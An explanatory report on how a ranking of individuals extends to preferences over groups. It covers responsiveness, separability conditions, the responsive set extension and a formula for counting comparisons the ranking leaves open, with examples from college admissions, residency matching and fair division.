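# From ranking individuals to ranking groups: order separability, responsive preferences and additive utilities

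## What does it mean to extend a ranking of individuals to groups?

Extending a ranking of individuals to groups means using a ranking of single people from best to worst to derive a preference between sets of people. The problem comes up in matching theory, the study of how to assign people to institutions or to each other. For example, a college ranks individual applicants but admits a whole class. It also comes up in social choice theory, the study of how preferences combine into collective decisions, as when a voter ranks individual candidates but is governed by a whole council. Economists call the problem "ranking sets of objects", and computer scientists often call it "order lifting".

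Suppose a chooser ranks four candidates, a, b, c and d, from best to worst, and two of them will serve together. There are six possible pairs: {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. The pair {a, b} seems obviously best and {c, d} obviously worst. The pair {a, c} also seems better than {b, c}, since c serves either way and a is better than b.

But the ranking does not determine whether {a, d} is better than {b, c}. Two choosers can rank the four candidates identically and still disagree. One who thinks a is outstanding and the other three are much alike will take {a, d}, while one who thinks a, b and c are nearly equal and d is far behind will take {b, c}. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) uses the same case, in which a college with two places compares its first and fourth choices with its second and third, to illustrate that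 many preferences over classes fit one ranking of students.

The easier judgement, {a, c} over {b, c}, relies on a condition called order separability, or responsiveness in matching theory. Roughly, the condition is that replacing a member of a group with a better outsider improves the group. This is plausible in many settings, but it does not follow from the ranking of individuals.

### Rankings, ties and gaps

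The sign ≥ means "at least as good as" between individuals, and ≽ means the same between groups. This report follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in defining strict preference and indifference. Group A is strictly better than group B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. The chooser is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A. For individuals, the strict sign is >.

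A ranking of individuals is complete (the chooser can compare any two people) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c). It is strict if no two people tie, as in a > b > c > d. Most of the theory assumes a strict ranking. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in their *Handbook of Utility Theory* survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, regard this as a fairly harmless simplification when the number of individuals is finite.

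Preferences over groups may be partial, which means that for some A and B neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. A and B are then incomparable, which is different from the chooser being indifferent between them. Suppose a fifth candidate, e, ranks between c and d, so that {a, e} is better than {a, d}. If the chooser is indifferent between {a, d} and {b, c}, then {a, e} must also be better than {b, c}. If {a, d} and {b, c} are incomparable, {a, e} and {b, c} may still be incomparable too.

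An extension rule turns any ranking of individuals into a preference over groups. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) gives the usual formal definition and requires the rule to order one-person groups as the ranking orders the people in them, so that {x} ≽ {y} exactly when x ≥ y. This requirement leaves nearly everything about larger groups open, including whether the rule must compare every pair of groups. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) first uses only the comparisons that responsiveness supports, which generally form a partial order, and then fixes a particular extension that makes the preference complete.

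The notation S ∪ {i} means the group S with person i added, and ∅ is the empty set, the group with nobody in it. Barberà and colleagues give the empty set a practical meaning. For a club considering new members, ∅ is the decision to admit nobody, and {x} ≻ ∅ means that admitting x alone is better than admitting nobody.

### Why people rank individuals

Each person is either in or out of a group, so n individuals give 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one. Ten candidates give 1,024 groups and twenty give more than a million. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Maly, 2021), a study of the computational side of the problem, starts from the point that nobody can be expected to write down a full preference over so many alternatives.

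Even when the size of the group is fixed, the number of possible groups can be very large. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) places medical graduates in hospital training posts in the United States. According to the NRMP's *Impact of Length of Rank Order List on Match Results* (2026), the training programs that filled all their places in 2026 had ranked 79.13 applicants on average, or 12.21 per place, which suggests six or seven places each. A program choosing 6 people from a list of 79 has about 278 million possible intakes, but it submits a ranking of only the 79 individuals.

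The matching procedure needs only that list, because it always compares one applicant with another. According to the NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm*, a full program takes on a new applicant only if it ranks that applicant above someone it is tentatively holding, who then loses the place.

The list alone, however, does not show whether a program prefers one outcome of the match to another, because that depends on how the program compares two whole intakes. Roth pointed out that the standard model of college admissions had left those preferences out. Several authors, including Roth himself in what he called an "incautious comment", had claimed that results for one-to-one matching carry over to colleges with many places. Some of those results could not be stated for colleges until someone specified how a college compares classes.

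### Three readings of a set

So far {a, b} has meant that a and b both serve. Much of the literature means something else by it. Barberà and colleagues separate three readings:

- All the members come, as with a committee or an entering class.
- Exactly one member comes, and chance picks which.
- Exactly one member comes, and the chooser picks which.

Maly calls the two broad cases "conjunctive", where the chooser gets everything in the set, and "disjunctive", where the set lists possibilities and only one of them will come about.

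The disjunctive readings are prominent partly because of voting theory. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a non-dictatorial voting rule always returns a single winner and can elect any of three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Theorists then turned to rules that may return several tied winners. To study those, they needed to know how a voter compares sets of tied winners when only one of the tied candidates will take office.

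Even in the smallest possible case, much depends on the reading. If x is better than y, where does {x, y} rank relative to {x} and {y}? Barberà and colleagues find a defence for each of six answers. The table sorts these defences by reading, with a dash where they offer none.

| Ranking of the three sets | All members come | Chance picks one | Chooser picks one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} | x is wanted, y is unwanted | The chooser maximises expected utility | – |
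| {x} ≻ {x, y} ~ {y} | – | The chooser looks only at the worst outcome | – |
| {x} ~ {x, y} ≻ {y} | – | The chooser looks only at the best outcome | Only the final pick matters |
| {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y} | Both are wanted | – | Having options matters too |
| {x} ≻ {y} ≻ {x, y} | Both are unwanted, y more so | – | – |
| {x, y} ≻ {x} ~ {y} | – | – | Only having options matters |

The last row is not an extension of the ranking at all, since it treats {x} and {y} as equal although x is better.

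The same dependence affects the conditions that theorists impose on extension rules. The Gärdenfors principle, for example, requires that a set improve when someone better than every current member is added and get worse when someone worse than every current member is added. This is hard to dispute if one member will be picked at random, because adding d to a draw between a and b can only lower the chooser's prospects. It is often wrong if the chooser gets all the members. A college with a free place does not make its class worse by admitting a competent fourth-choice applicant. The principle is also why many papers leave out the empty set. Any person x is trivially both better and worse than everyone in ∅, so {x} would have to be both better and worse than ∅.

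The opposite is true of order separability, the principle that replacing a member with a better outsider improves the group. In an exercise in *Set Preferences*, a set of lecture slides on computational social choice, Endriss (2020) asks whether {a, b, d} must be better than {a, c, d} when a > b > c > d. If all three people come, the answer should be yes, because a and d are there in either case and b is better than c. If the chooser will pick one person and cares only about the pick, the two sets are equally good, because the chooser takes a from either.

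Even when chance picks one member from each group, a member that both groups share can still affect the comparison. A cautious rule from Kelly (1977) counts A as at least as good as B only if every member of A is at least as good as every member of B. Endriss recommends it for a voter who does not know how ties will be broken and wants to be safe. Applied to the six pairs in the running example, it settles just 5 of the 15 comparisons. It cannot rank {a, c} above {b, c}, because the draw might produce c from the first pair and b from the second. This worry does not arise when both members serve, because c is included either way. Order separability and transitivity then settle every comparison among the six pairs except {a, d} against {b, c}.

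One person may even switch between ways of extending the same ranking. Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, discusses an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the first program when the description speaks of lives saved and the second when it speaks of deaths, although under both descriptions they rank 600 survivors above 200 and 200 above none. In Chang's account, people compare the sets of possible outcomes by their worst outcomes under the first description and by their best outcomes under the second. Chang proves that no change in the ranking of outcomes can reproduce such switches in general. The account leaves out the probabilities, so it is only one possible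 explanation of the experiment. Even if that explanation is wrong, the way a person extends a ranking is information about them that the ranking itself does not contain.

From here on, a group is a set of people who all join together. Some famous impossibility theorems about ranking sets, beginning with Kannai and Peleg's in 1984, rely on the Gärdenfors principle, which applies when chance picks one member of the set. These theorems therefore don't rule out ranking committees or classes by conditions suited to groups whose members all join.

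### Which preference comes first?

The word "extend" suggests that the ranking of individuals comes first and the preference over groups is derived from it. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, do not accept this order. They argue that an election for several seats produces an assembly, so the analysis has to start from voters' preferences over assemblies. They compare the voter to a shopper who says "I prefer bananas to apples". An economist would still start from the shopper's preferences over whole baskets, because someone who already has six bananas may well want an apple next.

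On this view, a ranking of candidates summarizes a preference over assemblies but loses some of the information in it. In one of their examples, two seats have two candidates each, and two voters agree on the better candidate for each seat. Both voters rank the assembly with both better candidates first and the one with both worse candidates last. They disagree about the two assemblies in between, because one voter would rather win the first seat and the other the second. This is the same problem as {a, d} against {b, c}. A faithful summary may also not exist. If a voter's view of one candidate depends on who else gets in, it is unclear what that voter's ranking of candidates would mean. Analysts usually get around this by assuming that preferences over assemblies are separable, as Benoît and Kornhauser had already noted in *On the separability of assembly preferences* (1999).

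Those who start from rankings of individuals mostly do so because people can supply that information. Ravier, Konieczny and colleagues argue in *From order lifting to social ranking* that ranking items is easier for people than ranking all possible sets of them. They also give an example of the reverse problem. A moviegoer compares streaming services, which are bundles of films, and an observer might want to infer which films the moviegoer likes. Inferring individual rankings from group preferences is called the social ranking problem.

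Barberà and colleagues think the difference between the two starting points is often "a matter of presentation" more than a real disagreement. That seems right as long as order separability holds. Roth's model, for instance, contains both a ranking of students and a preference over classes, linked by responsiveness. Roth notes that the ranking can be recovered from the preference by comparing classes with one student and the other places empty. Where order separability fails, Benoît and Kornhauser's argument is more convincing, because the outcome is a group and a ranking of individuals may misrepresent what the chooser thinks of that group. The ranking is still the natural place to start when nothing else has been written down, as with a residency program that has 79 names on its list.

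## What does order separability require?

Order separability requires the comparison of two people to come out the same way whoever else is in the group. Take any two people i and j, and any group S that contains neither of them. Then:

S ∪ {i} ≽ S ∪ {j} if and only if i ≥ j.

S may have any number of members, including none. If S is empty, the condition reduces to {i} ≽ {j} exactly when i ≥ j, which every extension rule satisfies by definition. So the condition adds a requirement only when S has members.

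The established name for this condition is responsiveness. Lucchetti, Moretti and Patrone (2013), in *Ranking sets of interacting objects via semivalues*, state it under that name for groups of every size. "Order separability" is more descriptive, since the condition makes the order of two people independent of who else is in the group. It also avoids an ambiguity, because many authors use "responsive" for a set of conditions that covers adding people to a group as well as exchanging them.

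### Checking the condition on four candidates

In the running example, the ranking is a > b > c > d. There are six ways to choose i and j, and the two remaining candidates can form four groups S (nobody, either one alone, or both), so the condition consists of 24 comparisons.

Six of these just repeat the ranking for one-person groups. Another six put the groups of three in the order {a, b, c} ≻ {a, b, d} ≻ {a, c, d} ≻ {b, c, d}, because any two groups of three differ in only one person. The remaining 12 compare pairs that have a member in common:

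| Shared member | Ranking of the others | Resulting order of the pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | b > c > d | {a, b} ≻ {a, c} ≻ {a, d} |
| b | a > c > d | {a, b} ≻ {b, c} ≻ {b, d} |
| c | a > b > d | {a, c} ≻ {b, c} ≻ {c, d} |
| d | a > b > c | {a, d} ≻ {b, d} ≻ {c, d} |

Together the rows rank {a, b} first, {a, c} second, {b, d} fifth and {c, d} last. They leave only the order of {a, d} and {b, c} undetermined. These two pairs have no member in common, so none of the 24 comparisons applies to them directly. Transitivity doesn't settle their order either, because getting from {a, d} to {b, c} means replacing a with b, which makes the pair worse, and d with c, which makes it better.

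The condition also gives no comparison between groups of different sizes, such as {a} and {b, c}, because every exchange is one for one.

### Strict and weak forms

The "if and only if" makes the condition cover strict preference too. Suppose i > j. Then i ≥ j holds, so S ∪ {i} ≽ S ∪ {j}. But j ≥ i fails, so S ∪ {j} ≽ S ∪ {i} fails too. Therefore S ∪ {i} ≻ S ∪ {j}, which means the chooser strictly prefers the group formed by adding the better person to S. If i and j tie, both comparisons hold and the chooser is indifferent between the two groups.

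The weak form keeps only one direction:

If i ≥ j, then S ∪ {i} ≽ S ∪ {j}.

*Assigning a Small Agreeable Set of Indivisible Items to Multiple Players* (Suksompong, 2016) uses this form for a group of friends who must agree on what to pack for a road trip. Swapping an item for one that a traveller likes at least as much never makes that traveller worse off, but might not make them better off.

The weak form therefore allows a chooser to be indifferent between two groups even when the only difference is that one has a better member in place of a worse one. For example, suppose a chooser judges a group only by its best member, and a is the best member of both {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}. The chooser is indifferent between the two groups, although b is better than c. This ranking violates the strict form but satisfies the weak form, because replacing a member with someone better never makes the group's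 best member worse. The two forms are equivalent for a chooser who is never indifferent between two different groups.

Even the weak form rules out every reversal, so S ∪ {j} can never be strictly better than S ∪ {i} when i is at least as good as j. It also requires these two sets to be comparable, so Kelly's cautious rule violates it by leaving {a, c} and {b, c} incomparable.

### How much complementarity does the condition allow?

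Barberà and colleagues describe responsiveness as reflecting "a basic lack of complementarity". *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (2024) correctly explains that this is because the relative ranking of two objects does not depend on which other objects come with them. But "lack of complementarity" suggests a stronger restriction than the condition imposes. People may work better together than apart, as long as this never reverses a comparison of two people.

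Suppose a chooser gives a, b, c and d the scores 12, 6, 5 and 1. The chooser scores a group by adding its members' scores, plus a bonus if it includes both c and d, because they make a good team. The pair {b, d} then scores 7, and {c, d} scores 6 plus the bonus.

With a bonus of half a point, c and d are complements, but {b, d} is still better than {c, d}, and every other comparison that order separability requires also holds. With a bonus of exactly one point, {b, d} and {c, d} tie, which only the weak form allows. With any larger bonus, {c, d} is better than {b, d} although b is better than c, so both forms fail.

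The same reasoning applies to people who get in each other's way. If a and b both insist on being in charge, the chooser might subtract points when they serve together. Subtracting more than one point would again cause a reversal, making {a, c} better than {a, b}. Lucchetti and colleagues object to responsiveness because it ignores both kinds of interaction. For example, someone may prefer red wine to white on its own but white to red with fish.

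They also describe how the condition is useful when a chooser must pick one object now and chance will supply the others later. If preferences are responsive, picking the better object is right whatever the others turn out to be. Similarly, an employer may have to fill one post before knowing who will take the others. Order separability lets the employer hire the better candidate without forecasting the rest of the team, provided the choice does not affect who else joins.

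### Roth's definition and groups of a fixed size

The term "responsive" comes from Roth's 1985 paper on college admissions, which gives each college a fixed quota of places and treats a vacant place as an element of the class. For example, a college with three places and one student has a class made up of that student and two vacancies. Preferences over classes are responsive if replacing a student or a vacancy with a preferred student from outside the class always gives the college a better class. A college with responsive preferences therefore prefers a class of its second and fourth choices to a class of its third and fourth.

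Because this definition includes vacancies, it covers additions as well as exchanges. If a college would rather admit a student than leave a place empty, filling a vacancy with that student improves the class. Roth's responsiveness can therefore rank some classes of different sizes, up to the quota, which order separability alone cannot do.

*Two-Sided Matching*, a set of lecture notes, splits the definition into two clauses. Both apply to a class J that still has a free place:

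- Adding i improves J if and only if i alone is better than nobody.
- Adding i to J is better than adding j if and only if i alone is better than j alone.

The clause that compares i with j is order separability up to the quota. The clause about adding i is a separate assumption, and its "if and only if" also means that admitting an unwelcome student never improves a class.

When every group must have exactly q members, Barberà and colleagues use a version of the condition that covers replacements but not additions. Let A be any group of q people, x a member of A, and y someone outside it. Then A is at least as good as the group formed by replacing x with y if and only if x ≥ y, and the new group is at least as good as A if and only if y ≥ x. This is order separability restricted to groups S with q − 1 members. For pairs drawn from four candidates, these are the 12 comparisons in the table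 above.

The requirements also vary in more recent work. Suksompong combines the weak form with monotonicity, the assumption that adding an item never makes a set worse. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* describes responsiveness and monotonicity as logically independent. *Swap Bounded Envy* (2025) defines responsiveness by comparing bundles of equal size, and calls additive utility a strong version of it.

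| Source | Exchanging a member for someone better | Adding a member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roth | Improves the group | Improves the group, up to the quota, if the newcomer is better than a vacancy |
| *Two-Sided Matching* | Improves the group | Improves the group, up to the quota, exactly when the newcomer is better than nobody |
| Barberà and colleagues | Improves the group | Does not arise, since the size is fixed |
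| Lucchetti and colleagues | Improves the group | No requirement |
| Suksompong | Never harms the group | Never harms the group |

These differences matter when someone uses one paper's theorem about "responsive preferences" in another paper. A proof that relies on the chooser welcoming every newcomer may not apply to a chooser who satisfies only order separability.

Even the fuller packages of conditions leave many comparisons open. Suksompong gives two complete preferences over the subsets of three items that satisfy monotonicity and responsiveness. Both rank the single items a > b > c, and they differ only in how they compare {a} with {b, c}. One ranks {b, c} higher because more items are always better, and the other ranks {a} higher because having a matters more than anything else.

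### Membership separability

Membership separability concerns whether a person is welcome at all. In symbols, for any person i and any group S that does not contain i:

S ∪ {i} ≽ S if and only if {i} ≽ ∅.

If a chooser can compare every pair of groups, order separability implies that adding someone worse than having nobody makes any group worse. Adding someone better than having nobody never makes a group worse, but might not improve it. For example, a chooser who judges a group only by its best member may think b is better than having nobody and still be indifferent between {a} and {a, b}.

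Barberà and colleagues call this condition "separability". The name is still common in voting theory. For example, *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) studies voters with "separable preferences" over sets of objects. But Benoît and Kornhauser use "separable" for preferences over whole assemblies in elections, where the main concern is comparing candidates. Readers therefore have to check how each paper defines the word.

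Neither membership separability nor order separability implies the other. Membership separability compares i with an empty place, not with another person as order separability does, so it can look like a special case of order separability if one thinks of a vacancy as another candidate.

Barberà and colleagues give an order for three people, x, y and z, that satisfies membership separability:

{x, y, z} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {x, z} ≻ {y, z} ≻ {z} ≻ {y} ≻ {x} ≻ ∅.

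Larger groups always rank higher, so adding anyone improves any group, including the empty one. But order separability fails, because z alone is better than y alone, while {x, y} is better than {x, z}. Every other comparison of pairs violates it too. Individuals rank z > y > x, so {y, z} would have to be the best pair, but it is the worst. This preference could make sense for three musicians if z is the best soloist but the worst ensemble player, and x is the reverse.

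The survey gives this order as an example of a separable preference that no additive utility can represent. It also shows why fixed-size conditions can mislead. The preference over pairs is responsive to the ranking x > y > z, but the ranking of single people is z > y > x. Order separability requires one ranking to work at every size, so this preference fails it.

Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets*, study a class of preferences with this structure, which they call "leveled". A larger set is always better, and the chooser may order sets of the same size in any way. Their example is political parties dividing up ministerial posts, where each party cares first about how many posts it gets and only then about which ones. Every leveled preference satisfies membership separability, because any addition is an improvement. But many violate order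 separability, because the ranking of larger sets need not follow the ranking of single posts.

For the reverse case, suppose a chooser has one job to fill and regards any second person as a nuisance:

{a} ≻ {b} ≻ {c} ≻ ∅ ≻ {a, b} ≻ {a, c} ≻ {b, c} ≻ {a, b, c}.

Order separability holds because the individuals are ranked a > b > c and the pairs are ranked {a, b} > {a, c} > {b, c}, as the individual ranking requires. Membership separability fails because b alone is better than nobody, but adding b to {a} makes the group worse.

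Matching theory can accommodate this chooser with a quota of one. The quota rules out groups of two or three, and the remaining preference, {a} ≻ {b} ≻ {c} ≻ ∅, is responsive in Roth's sense.

### Strong independence implies both

Strong independence extends the same idea from single people to whole groups. For any groups A and B, and any group C that has no member in common with either:

A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C.

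The condition also appears in probability theory, where the sets are events and ≽ means "at least as likely as". According to Barberà and colleagues, who call it "strong extended independence", de Finetti identified it as a necessary condition for representing such comparisons by numerical probabilities.

Applying strong independence with A = {i}, B = {j} and C = S gives {i} ≽ {j} if and only if S ∪ {i} ≽ S ∪ {j}. Since {i} ≽ {j} exactly when i ≥ j, this is order separability.

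Taking A = {i}, B = ∅ and C = S gives membership separability: {i} ≽ ∅ if and only if S ∪ {i} ≽ S. This step requires the empty set to be among the groups the chooser compares.

The converse fails even for a chooser who satisfies both order separability and membership separability. Those conditions apply when one person is exchanged or added at a time, whereas strong independence also applies when A and B differ in several people. Suppose a fifth candidate, f, ranks below d, and a chooser always prefers larger groups and compares groups of equal size by adding up their members' scores. In groups of two, a, b, c, d and f score 20, 9, 8, 2 and 1. In groups of any other size, a scores 10 and the other scores stay the same. Perhaps a works best with a single partner.

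Order separability holds because the scores follow the ranking a > b > c > d > f at every size. Membership separability holds because adding anyone to a group always improves it. But {a, d} is better than {b, c} by 22 points to 17, while {b, c, f} is better than {a, d, f} by 18 to 13. Adding f to both pairs reverses the comparison, which strong independence forbids.

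## Which groups can be compared from the ranking alone?

Order separability lets us directly compare two groups of the same size only when they differ in one person. With transitivity, we can also compare groups when a series of replacements, each an improvement, turns one into the other. In the running example, with a > b > c > d, replacing c with a turns {c, d} into {a, d}, and then replacing d with b gives {a, b}. Both steps are improvements, so {a, b} is better than {c, d}, although the two pairs have nobody in common.

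The comparisons that follow in this way form the responsive set extension, a partial order on groups. Anyone who has this ranking and meets the conditions must accept all of these comparisons, whatever else they think about the people involved.

### Building the responsive set extension

The construction has three stages:

1. Replacements. For any group S and any two people i and j outside it with i > j, put S ∪ {i} above S ∪ {j}.
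2. Additions. If the chooser welcomes every member, put S ∪ {i} above S for every person i outside S.
3. Chains. Whenever A is above B and B is above C, put A above C, and continue until this produces nothing new.

Four people form 16 groups, counting the empty one, so there are 120 pairs of groups to compare. We can settle 24 of these comparisons by replacing one person, 32 by adding one person, and another 54 by chaining such steps. Ten stay open, of which nine are between groups of different sizes, such as {a} and {b, c}, and the tenth is between {a, d} and {b, c}.

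The second stage is reasonable for someone collecting valuables, but not for someone who would rather leave a seat empty than give it to d. This doesn't affect comparisons between groups of the same size, because replacements keep a group's size fixed and additions increase it, so a chain between two such groups cannot include an addition.

*Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) uses this order to study how to divide objects fairly among people who have ranked only single objects. Its formula for a replacement mistakenly swaps the two objects, but the sentence introducing the formula is correct.

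### Four equivalent definitions

There are four ways to define when A is at least as good as B in the responsive set extension:

- Replacement chains: it is possible to turn B into A by replacing members with better outsiders and, if A is larger, adding people. The chain may have no steps, so every group is at least as good as itself.
- Pairing: each member of B can have a different member of A as a partner, and the partner always ranks at least as high. This is what it means for A to dominate B.
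- Counting: for every person in the ranking, A has at least as many members at or above that person as B has.
- Additive utilities: A's total is at least B's for every additive utility that fits the ranking. An additive utility gives each individual a number and values a group at the sum of its members' numbers. It fits the ranking if people who rank higher have higher numbers. When the groups differ in size, the numbers must also be positive, because the chooser welcomes everyone.

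Economists call the counting definition stochastic dominance. The name comes from lotteries, where a person receives each object with some probability, and lotteries are compared by adding up the probabilities of all objects at least as good as a given one. When the group is certain, every probability is 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of objects in the group that are at least as good as the given one.

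The table applies the counting definition to two comparisons from the running example.

| Members at or above | {a, c} | {b, d} | {a, d} | {b, c} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Counting members from the top of the ranking down, {a, c} never has fewer than {b, d} and sometimes has more, so it is better. But {a, d} has more members than {b, c} when we count down to a and fewer when we count down to c, so the ranking alone does not make either pair at least as good as the other.

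### Why the definitions agree

Suppose groups A and B each have k members and the ranking has no ties. Let x₁ > x₂ > … > xₖ be the members of A from best to worst, and y₁ > y₂ > … > yₖ the members of B.

A chain of replacements that turns B into A also pairs the members of the two groups. Each replacement pairs the person who leaves with the better person who arrives, and everyone else with themselves. Linking these pairs across the whole chain matches each member of B with a distinct member of A, who ranks at least as high.

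Suppose each member of B is paired with a different member of A who ranks at least as high. Then, for any person r in the ranking, each member of B at or above r has a different partner in A who is also at or above r. So A has at least as many members at or above r as B does.

The counts let us compare the groups position by position. For each t from 1 to k, B has t members at or above yₜ, so A must have at least t members there too, which means that A's t-th best member, xₜ, is at least as good as yₜ.

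The comparison by position gives a chain of replacements, which completes the circle of implications. The chain replaces y₁ with x₁, then y₂ with x₂, and so on down to yₖ. Just before yₜ is replaced, the group consists of x₁ to xₜ₋₁ and yₜ to yₖ. Since xₜ ranks below x₁ to xₜ₋₁ and above yₜ₊₁ to yₖ, it is either yₜ itself, in which case nothing changes, or someone outside the group who is better than yₜ.

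The order of the replacements matters. If we turn {b, c} into {a, b} by starting at the bottom, we have to replace c with b, who is already in the group. Starting at the top avoids this problem, because a replaces b first and b can then replace c.

Aziz and colleagues state that the chain and pairing definitions are equivalent but give no argument. They get from counts to a pairing with Hall's theorem, a general result about when everyone on one side can have a different acceptable partner on the other. Sorting is enough here because a single ranking determines which partners are acceptable.

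With additive utilities, if A dominates B, every utility that fits the ranking gives each member of A at least as high a number as their partner in B, so A's total is at least as high.

If A does not dominate B, there must be some person r for whom B has more members at or above r than A has. If everyone at or above r gets 1 point and everyone below gets 0, B leads by at least 1 point. To make the numbers follow the ranking, we can add 1/(kn) of a point for each place a person ranks above last, where n is the number of people in the ranking and k is the size of each group. These additions total less than 1 point for any group, so B stays ahead, and the additive utilities don't all favour A.

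This result also covers people whose utilities are not additive. If all additive utilities agree on how two groups of the same size compare, everyone whose preferences are transitive and satisfy order separability must accept that comparison, because a chain of replacements establishes it. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* calls the comparisons shared by all responsive extensions "responsive dominance", which is the same order for groups of the same size.

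### A test for two groups

The comparison by position gives a simple test for two groups of the same size:

1. Sort each group from best to worst.
2. Compare the best member of one with the best member of the other, then the second best with the second best, and so on.
3. If one group is at least as high in every position, it is at least as good. If each group is ahead somewhere, the comparison is open.

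Suppose a residency program is comparing two possible intakes, identifying each applicant by their place on its list. The intake 3, 10, 22, 41, 50, 66 is better than 5, 12, 22, 48, 60, 70 because it is ahead in five positions and level in the other. If the 79th applicant replaces the 66th in the first intake, the list no longer determines which intake is better, because the first is ahead in four positions but behind in the last, and the list does not show how much that matters.

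People who belong to both groups can be left out before sorting because they add the same amount to both counts at every rank. Any people who tie in the ranking can go in any order.

Testing two given groups is therefore easy even when they are large. Finding a division of objects in which everyone's share passes the test against everyone else's is much harder. Aziz and colleagues report that deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it could be used to solve many other hard problems quickly. They do, however, give a fast method for two people.

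### What an open comparison means

The pair {a, d} is ahead of {b, c} in the first position and behind in the second. Two additive utilities that fit the ranking a > b > c > d show that either pair can be better:

| | a | b | c | d | {a, d} | {b, c} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First chooser | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Second chooser | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 11 |

The first chooser's numbers have their biggest gap just below a, and the second chooser's just below c. One pair has more members at or above the cut than the other only in these two places. The choosers agree on the other 14 comparisons of pairs.

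Open comparisons limit what an observer can conclude about fairness. Aziz and colleagues give an example in which two people divide four objects, w, x, y and z. The first person ranks them w > x > y > z and receives w and z. The second ranks them x > y > w > z and receives x and y. The second person has their two favourite objects, so they cannot envy the first. Whether the first person envies the second depends on utilities that the ranking doesn't determine. The division is therefore possibly but not necessarily free of envy, because only some of the utilities that fit the rankings make it so.

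Aziz and Hassidim call stochastic dominance "a very conservative extension" because few divisions count as necessarily fair under it. The same difficulty arises in *Ordinal fair division under quotas* (Bogomolnaia, 2025), where each person receives a set number of objects. That number can differ from person to person, but every share a given person could receive is the same size. Even so, the ranking alone doesn't determine whether someone prefers {a, d} or {b, c}.

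Leaving some comparisons open can also change which collective choices are possible. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* considers a group choosing a stretch of a line for an unpleasant facility, such as a landfill. Each person has a least preferred point and wants the facility as far from it as possible. If everyone compares stretches of a fixed length by a suitable complete extension rule, any choice rule that is immune to misreporting and respects unanimous first choices must pick one of the two extreme stretches. If people use only responsive dominance, such a rule can pick a stretch in the middle. The usual argument for ruling out middle stretches fails because someone whose worst point is in the interior may be unable to compare the two extremes.

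### How many comparisons are open?

Mathematicians call the comparison by position the Gale order. *Comparability in Bruhat orders* (Boretsky, Cornejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the probability that two random elements are comparable as one of the most basic statistics of any partial order. An exact formula gives this probability for groups of a fixed size.

To derive the formula, we read down the ranking and keep a running score. We add 1 for each person who is only in A, subtract 1 for each person who is only in B, and skip anyone in both groups or neither. By the counting definition, A dominates B exactly when the score never falls below zero.

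These scores correspond to walks counted in *Catwalks, Sandsteps and Pascal Pyramids* (Guy, 2000). Each step goes north for a person only in A, south for a person only in B, east for a person in both groups and west for a person in neither. The walk must never go south of its starting line.

There are C(n, k)² ordered pairs of groups (A, B), including each group paired with itself, where C(n, k) is the number of groups of k people from n. Subtracting the pairs in which the score falls below zero at some point leaves the pairs in which A dominates B.

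In each of these pairs, there is a first person at whom the score reaches −1. Exchanging the memberships of A and B from the top of the ranking down to that person leaves A with k + 1 members and B with k − 1, because B had one more member than A in that part of the ranking. The exchange is reversible. If A has k + 1 members and B has k − 1, the score ends at 2, so there must be a first person at whom it reaches 1, and exchanging memberships down to that person restores the original pair. The number of pairs to subtract is therefore C(n, k−1) × C(n, k+1).

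The number of ordered pairs in which A dominates B is then

C(n, k)² − C(n, k−1) × C(n, k+1) = C(n+1, k) × C(n+1, k+1) / (n+1).

These are the Narayana numbers, which OEIS's *A001263*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists with many other things they count.

For pairs from four people, the formula gives 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. Six of these compare a pair with itself, which leaves 14 settled comparisons out of 15. For triples from six people, it gives 35 × 35 / 7 = 175. Subtracting the 20 comparisons of a triple with itself leaves 155 settled comparisons out of 190. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

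| Choice | Possible groups | Comparisons | Settled | Open | Share open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 from 4 | 6 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| 3 from 6 | 20 | 190 | 155 | 35 | 18% |
| 4 from 8 | 70 | 2,415 | 1,694 | 721 | 30% |
| 5 from 10 | 252 | 31,626 | 19,152 | 12,474 | 39% |

The four-person example is therefore unusually favourable. When half the candidates are chosen, the share of open comparisons grows with the size of the group. It is about 65% when choosing 10 people from 20, and it approaches 100% for very large groups. For a residency program choosing 6 people from a list of 79, about 69% of the comparisons between possible intakes are open.

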